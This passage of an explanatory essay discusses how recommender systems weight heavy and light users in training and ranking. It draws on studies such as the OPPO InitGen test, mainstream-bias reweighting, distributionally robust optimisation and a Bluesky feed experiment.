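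The rule specifies what such a feed must leave out, but not what should replace it. One option is to show posts from accounts a person follows, newest first. Facebook introduced a tab like this in 2022, according to Fortune (2022), and Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* describes a similar "Latest" view on Instagram for tablets.

A chronological feed shows Ruth posts from the accounts she chose, but it gives the most space to whoever posts most. If she follows a football club that posts 40 times a day and 19 accordion repairers who each post once a day, the club takes up 40 of the 59 daily posts in her feed, or 68%. The old ranking also influenced her choices, because it helped determine which accounts she discovered. A new user who follows nobody would have no posts to see.

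The other obvious option is to show everyone what is popular. The ranking then no longer depends on Ruth's behaviour, but it still depends on everyone else's. Like shrinkage for a user with no history, this does little harm to people with common tastes but serves people with rare tastes badly.

Which items count as popular also depends on how the platform weights users' actions. If it weights them all equally, heavy users largely decide what everyone sees, even if most people prefer something else.

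## Changing how much each person's behaviour counts

A platform has to choose between counting actions equally and counting people equally when it trains a model, just as it does when it builds a feed of popular posts. Training adjusts the model to make its total error small, and that total depends on how the platform adds up the errors.

### Three ways to add up errors

Write $L_u$ for a model's average error on user $u$'s actions, $n_u$ for the number of those actions, and $N$ for the number of users. A platform could minimise any of these totals:

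$$\text{action-equal}=\frac{\sum_u n_uL_u}{\sum_u n_u}\qquad \text{person-equal}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_u L_u\qquad \text{worst-group}=\max_g\frac{1}{N_g}\sum_{u\in g}L_u$$

In the last total, $g$ runs over groups of users and $N_g$ is the size of group $g$. The action-equal total gives someone with 100 actions 50 times the influence of someone with two, while the person-equal total gives them the same influence. The worst-group total depends only on the group with the highest average error.

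Take the invented app with 10 heavy users who make 100 actions each and 90 light users who make two each. Suppose engineers can choose between three models, which get these shares of their predictions wrong:

| | Heavy users | Light users | Action-equal | Person-equal | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 40% | 15% | 37% | 40% |
| Model B | 40% | 20% | 37% | 22% | 40% |
| Model C | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

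Counting actions equally favours model A, which makes twice as many errors for light users as model B. Counting people equally favours B, which makes four times as many errors for heavy users as A. Comparing the models by the total for the worst-off group favours C, although each group would do better under A or B.

The three totals lead to different choices only because none of the available models gets 10% wrong for heavy users and 20% wrong for light ones. If a larger model could do that, it would be the best choice under all three. The choice of weights therefore matters most when a model is too small, or has too little data, to fit everybody.

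Heavy users may deserve extra weight, since someone who plays music all day has more to lose from bad recommendations than someone who opens the app twice a month. But heavy use can also be impulsive, as in the model of moreish content. People also use a service more when it already suits them, so weighting them by how much they use it partly favours those it already serves well.

### Settings between actions and people

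A platform can also choose a weighting between the two extremes. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* gives each user a total weight of $n_u^{\alpha}$, where an $\alpha$ of 1 counts actions equally and an $\alpha$ of 0 counts people equally. In the example, the ten heavy users have 85% of the weight when $\alpha$ is 1, 44% when it is 0.5 and 10% when it is 0.

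The paper compared the two extremes on three public datasets by the share of hidden items that appeared in each user's top 20. With matrix factorisation, counting people equally found 7% more of the hidden items in location check-ins from Gowalla. Counting actions equally found 13% more in Amazon book reviews, and the two were nearly tied on Yelp. With LightGCN, a stronger model, the differences were about 2% or less.

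Users with niche tastes also did better under the action-equal setting on the Amazon data, probably because many heavy users share their tastes. Active users with niche tastes supplied 45% of its records. The researchers found evidence that such records are especially useful by training a model on a random fifth of users, adding people from one group to the training data, and testing the model on the original fifth again.

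Some of that advantage comes from volume, since the researchers added equal numbers of people and an active niche user left three to four times as many records as an inactive one. But active mainstream users helped less, even though they left about as many records as active niche users. Cutting every heavy user's weight could therefore hurt light users with rare tastes, who depend on heavy users with similar tastes.

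Formulas that favour light users often favour them less than they appear to. *A Simple yet Effective Negative Sampling Plugin for Constructing Positive Sample Pairs* (2026) gives user $u$ the weight $1/\log(a\,n_u+1)$, where $a$ controls how much the weights vary. With $a = 1$, a light user in the example gets 4.2 times the weight of a heavy one. If that weight applies to each record, the ten heavy users still account for 57% of the total weight.

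Moving towards equal weight per person also makes the training data noisier, because a few records from light users then count for a lot. A standard measure of this cost is the *effective sample size*, where $w_i$ is the weight on record $i$:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The example has 1,180 records. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, they are worth about 517 equally weighted records, and with $\alpha$ at 0, about 222. The formula overstates the loss somewhat, because it treats a heavy user's 100 actions as 100 independent pieces of evidence.

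Fake accounts are another risk. Suppose somebody adds 25 accounts that each like one post. Together, the accounts have 2% of the influence if the platform counts actions equally and 20% if it counts people equally. If each account takes 100 actions instead, they have 68% under the first rule and still 20% under the second. Counting people equally limits what a few hyperactive accounts can do, but it makes each new account more valuable. A platform could give accounts full weight only after some weeks of normal use, though Ruth's activity would then also count for less in her first weeks.

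### A live test at OPPO

Most studies of reweighting use old public datasets. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *InitGen*, tested it on real users of a phone assistant made by the Chinese company OPPO. The assistant has over 150 million monthly users and suggests questions when someone opens it. The researchers sorted users into bands by activity and gave each band the weight

$$w_g=\sigma(\bar c-c_g)+0.5$$

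Here $c_g$ is the percentage of suggestions that people in the band click on, $\bar c$ is the average for all users, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the average is 1%, a band that clicks on 2% of suggestions gets a weight of 0.77, and a band that clicks on 0.5% gets 1.12. More active bands generally clicked more often, so their weights were lower.

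| Users | Click rate without weights | Click rate with weights | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below-average click rate in the past | 0.78% | 0.85% | +9.0% |
| Above-average click rate in the past | 2.01% | 2.03% | +1.0% |
| Everyone | 1.06% | 1.12% | +5.7% |

The less responsive users gained, and the more responsive users did no worse, with a change small enough to be chance. This is good evidence that a platform can shift some weight away from its most responsive users without making their results noticeably worse. But the weights were mild, so the test is weak evidence about what would happen if everyone counted equally. It also measured only clicks, and people who rarely click on suggestions may still use the assistant often.

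### Extra weight for people the model serves badly

A person can have a long record and still get poor recommendations. Li, Urbano and Hanjalic (2023), in *Mitigating Mainstream Bias in Recommendation via Cost-sensitive Learning*, therefore based the weights on accuracy instead of activity. They trained an ordinary model, measured its NDCG for each user on hidden items, and retrained it with more weight on the users who had scored badly. At the strongest setting, the user with the lowest score counted 80 times as much as the user with the highest. NDCG changed as follows:

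| Fifth of users, by original accuracy | MovieLens | BeerAdvocate | Amazon music | Amazon instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | +3.9% | +3.0% | +5.5% | +4.5% |
| Second | +3.5% | −3.2% | +4.0% | +2.6% |
| Middle | +0.6% | −4.3% | +2.0% | +0.9% |
| Fourth | −0.3% | −3.1% | −0.2% | −1.0% |
| Highest | −1.1% | −2.5% | −5.2% | −2.9% |
| Everyone | +0.8% | −2.5% | +0.1% | +0.1% |

On three of the four datasets, results improved for the worst-served users and the overall average barely changed. On the fourth, a collection of beer reviews called BeerAdvocate, results got worse for four fifths of users.

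The table probably overstates the method's benefit, because it groups people by the original model's score on the same test. Some people were in the lowest fifth by chance and would have moved up under almost any retrained model, and some in the highest fifth would have moved down. When the researchers instead grouped people by how typical their tastes were, the least typical fifth gained 3.1% on MovieLens and 0.2% on each Amazon dataset, and lost 2.9% on BeerAdvocate. But these figures may understate the benefit, because unusual taste is a poor predictor of who gets bad recommendations.

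The method also can't identify the lightest users, because a score based on one or two hidden items is mostly noise. The researchers consider four hidden items the bare minimum. They required at least five items per user in each of the training, validation and test sets, which excluded anyone with fewer than 15 items in total.

### Fine-tuning for unusual tastes

Another approach is to identify people with unusual tastes and *fine-tune* the model for them, which means training it further on selected data. To identify such people, Ziwei Zhu and James Caverlee proposed four measures of how mainstream a person is. When Li, Urbano and Hanjalic compared the four on MovieLens, the scores differed so much that the same user could count as mainstream by one measure and niche by another.

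*Leave No User Behind* (2021), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, adds a second network that is trained to reconstruct each user's characteristics from what the recommender has learned. Training both networks together pushes the recommender to keep information about everyone, including people who resemble few others. The method does not sort people.

*Countering Mainstream Bias via End-to-End Adaptive Local Learning* (2024) found that recommendations for niche users need more rounds of training to reach their best than those for mainstream users. Engineers who stop training when average accuracy peaks may therefore stop too early for niche users. The paper's method adjusts each user's weight during training so that accuracy peaks at about the same time for everyone. It also combines several smaller networks in different proportions for different users, so that niche users don't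 have to share one set of patterns with everybody else.

### Training for the worst case

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) gave an influential argument for protecting the worst-served group. A small group contributes little to the average error, so a model trained to minimise that average tends to serve the group badly. Some of its members then leave, and the group has even less influence on the next round of training. The researchers proved that this process can make a model unfair even if it starts out fair. Wen, Yi and colleagues, in *Distributionally-robust Recommendations for Improving Worst-case User Experience*, also found that the gap between groups widened in a simulated recommender.

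Hashimoto and colleagues proposed *distributionally robust optimisation* as a remedy. It trains a model to minimise the highest error over a range of populations similar to the one in the data, including ones where a small group makes up a larger share. They proved that this limits the small group's error at every step.

The simplest version uses known groups. It measures each group's error, raises the weight of the group with the highest error, trains a little more and repeats. In the example, this would lead towards model C. But Acharya, Wardrope and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving minimax group fairness in sequential recommendation* that such methods struggle when people belong to several groups. *Fair Recommender Systems for Intersecting Groups* (2026) notes that $G$ groups can overlap in up to $2^G$ combinations. Ten yes-or-no characteristics would give 1,024 combinations,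 many with hardly any members.

These methods also require knowing who belongs to which group. The log is enough to group people by activity, but grouping them by gender or ethnicity raises the same privacy problem as separate models for demographic groups.

Acharya and colleagues also tested a version that needs no labels, based on *conditional value at risk*, a measure from finance. In each small batch of training records, it updates the model only on those with the highest errors. If five predictions have errors of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, ordinary training reduces the average of all five, which is 0.4, while training on the worst two reduces the average of just those two, which is 0.8.

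When the model predicts Ruth's behaviour badly, it may have neglected her taste for accordions, or her nephew may have watched cartoons on her phone. Training on the worst errors gives more weight to both. It would also give heavy weight to fake accounts that click at random, because their clicks can't be predicted. *On the Fairness of Randomized Trials for Recommendation with Heterogeneous Demographics* (2020) adds that robust training can be unstable, depends on how engineers define a "similar" population, and often produces much the same model as ordinary training.

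The worst-group total can also stay the same when predictions improve for other groups. Suppose no model can be wrong less than 35% of the time for people without settled habits. A model that is wrong 35% of the time for everyone then scores the same as one that is wrong 35% of the time for those people and 10% of the time for everyone else. A sensible platform would use the average to break the tie.

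### Re-ranking for equal quality

A platform can also leave training alone and change the finished lists. Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation*, compared the most active 5% of shoppers in Amazon data with everyone else. Their method picks each person's final ten items from a longer list. It maximises the total predicted score while keeping the difference in average accuracy between the two groups below a set limit. With a neural recommender on the grocery data, NDCG (out of 100) changed as follows:

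| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Most active 5% | 68.3 | 50.0 |
| Everyone else | 36.1 | 39.2 |
| All shoppers | 38.9 | 40.1 |

The gap between the most active shoppers and the others shrank by two thirds, but 86% of the reduction came from giving the most active shoppers worse lists. Their loss helped nobody, because re-ranking gives each person a separate list and the platform could have improved the other shoppers' lists without changing those of the most active. Training differs because groups share the model's parameters, so a worse fit for one group can allow a better fit for another.

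The improvement for everyone else is also hard to rely on. In *Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Rahmani, Naghiaei and colleagues (2022) point out that the original method used information about which candidate items each person had really chosen, which a platform doesn't know in advance. They repeated the study with estimates of those choices, using eight datasets and six algorithms. On average, the gap fell by 42% and overall accuracy rose by 4.4%.

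The results behind these averages vary widely depending on how the researchers grouped users. On the review site Epinions, re-ranking with the same kind of neural recommender cut the gap between the most active 5% of users and the rest by 86%. It cut the gap between the fifth of users with the most popular items in their histories and everyone else by only 19%.

On Last.fm, the most active users already had slightly worse recommendations than others, so the method did not change the lists. Under the other grouping, the advantaged users' accuracy was almost twice that of everyone else, and narrowing the gap reduced overall accuracy slightly. Whether there was any unfairness to correct therefore depended on the choice of groups.

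### The Bluesky experiment

Platforms can also change how much each person's posts count. William Brady and colleagues at Northwestern University and the University of Chicago tested this on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. They published the results in Nature in 2026 as *Redesigning Algorithms to Intervene on Social Norm Misperceptions During a National Election*.

Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an experiment in which researchers recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans who actively used Bluesky and randomly gave each of them one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed the newest first. The third, called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of extreme users and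 people who post a lot. The team analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed participants every week.

Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that, before any ranking, 6% of Bluesky posts were toxic and nearly a quarter contained political language. Northwestern reports that the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. Kellogg Insight gives a lower figure of 57.3% for political posts alone after the election.

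The diversified feed showed people less toxic and outraged content than the engagement feed, both before and after the election, although neither account gives the size of the reduction. After the election, people with the diversified feed also said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. The engagement feed didn't significantly change how much participants posted, liked or shared.

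This is unusually direct evidence that a feed can give its most active posters less prominence without making people enjoy it less, but weaker evidence about why. According to Northwestern, the diversified feed also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. But according to Kellogg Insight, the algorithm did not moderate content and only reduced the volume of certain accounts. If Northwestern's description is right, some of the drop in toxicity follows directly from the design. Testing a feed that only limited prolific posters would show how much of the drop came from that change alone.

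Bluesky's users also lean left, and people might react differently over more than two months. The study changed whose posts people saw, so it doesn't show what would happen if a platform gave heavy users' likes and views less weight in training.

A chronological feed also changes whose posts get attention. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a switch to a chronological feed that showed people only posts from accounts they had retweeted before. Users made 1.5 fewer retweets on average but spread them more evenly over those accounts. Engagement rose in about a third of the simulated months.

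### Who chooses the weights

Engineers usually decide how much each person's behaviour counts, sometimes without treating it as a decision. The standard way of training LightGCN draws the same number of examples from every user, while the older method it builds on draws them in proportion to each user's activity. A team that switches between them changes whose behaviour counts, even if it only wanted a more accurate model. The weights X publishes for likes and replies don't show how much each user counted in training, because X applies them after the model has made its predictions.

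A company has a reasonable claim to decide how much each person's behaviour counts, since it pays to run the service and loses money if people leave. But its data comes disproportionately from the people who use the service most, and those who have left have no influence on its experiments. Asking users to vote wouldn't settle this either, because someone would have to decide whether a person who opens the app twice a month gets a full vote.

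Bluesky gives users some say in how much each person's behaviour counts, because anyone can build a feed there. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) describes one creator who shows only posts from accounts below a certain number of followers. But of 88,302 active custom feeds, 78.8% had no active consumers by the paper's definition. Some of these feeds may still have readers who don't take an active part, but the creators get little indication of whether the weights suit those readers.

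Custom feeds also make it easier to test different weights in public. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a Bluesky feed of academic papers whose operators can randomly assign users to different algorithms and compare their engagement and satisfaction. According to the paper, results from Bluesky, or from one feed's audience, may not hold elsewhere.

Choosing a feed gives people control over whose posts they see, but much less control over how the ranking model is trained. Ruth can pick a feed that favours small accounts without affecting Colin's. If light users counted for more in a ranking model they share, however, its predictions for Colin would change too. Platforms could at least show the effect of this weighting by training the model with several values of $\alpha$ and publishing its accuracy for heavy and light users under each.
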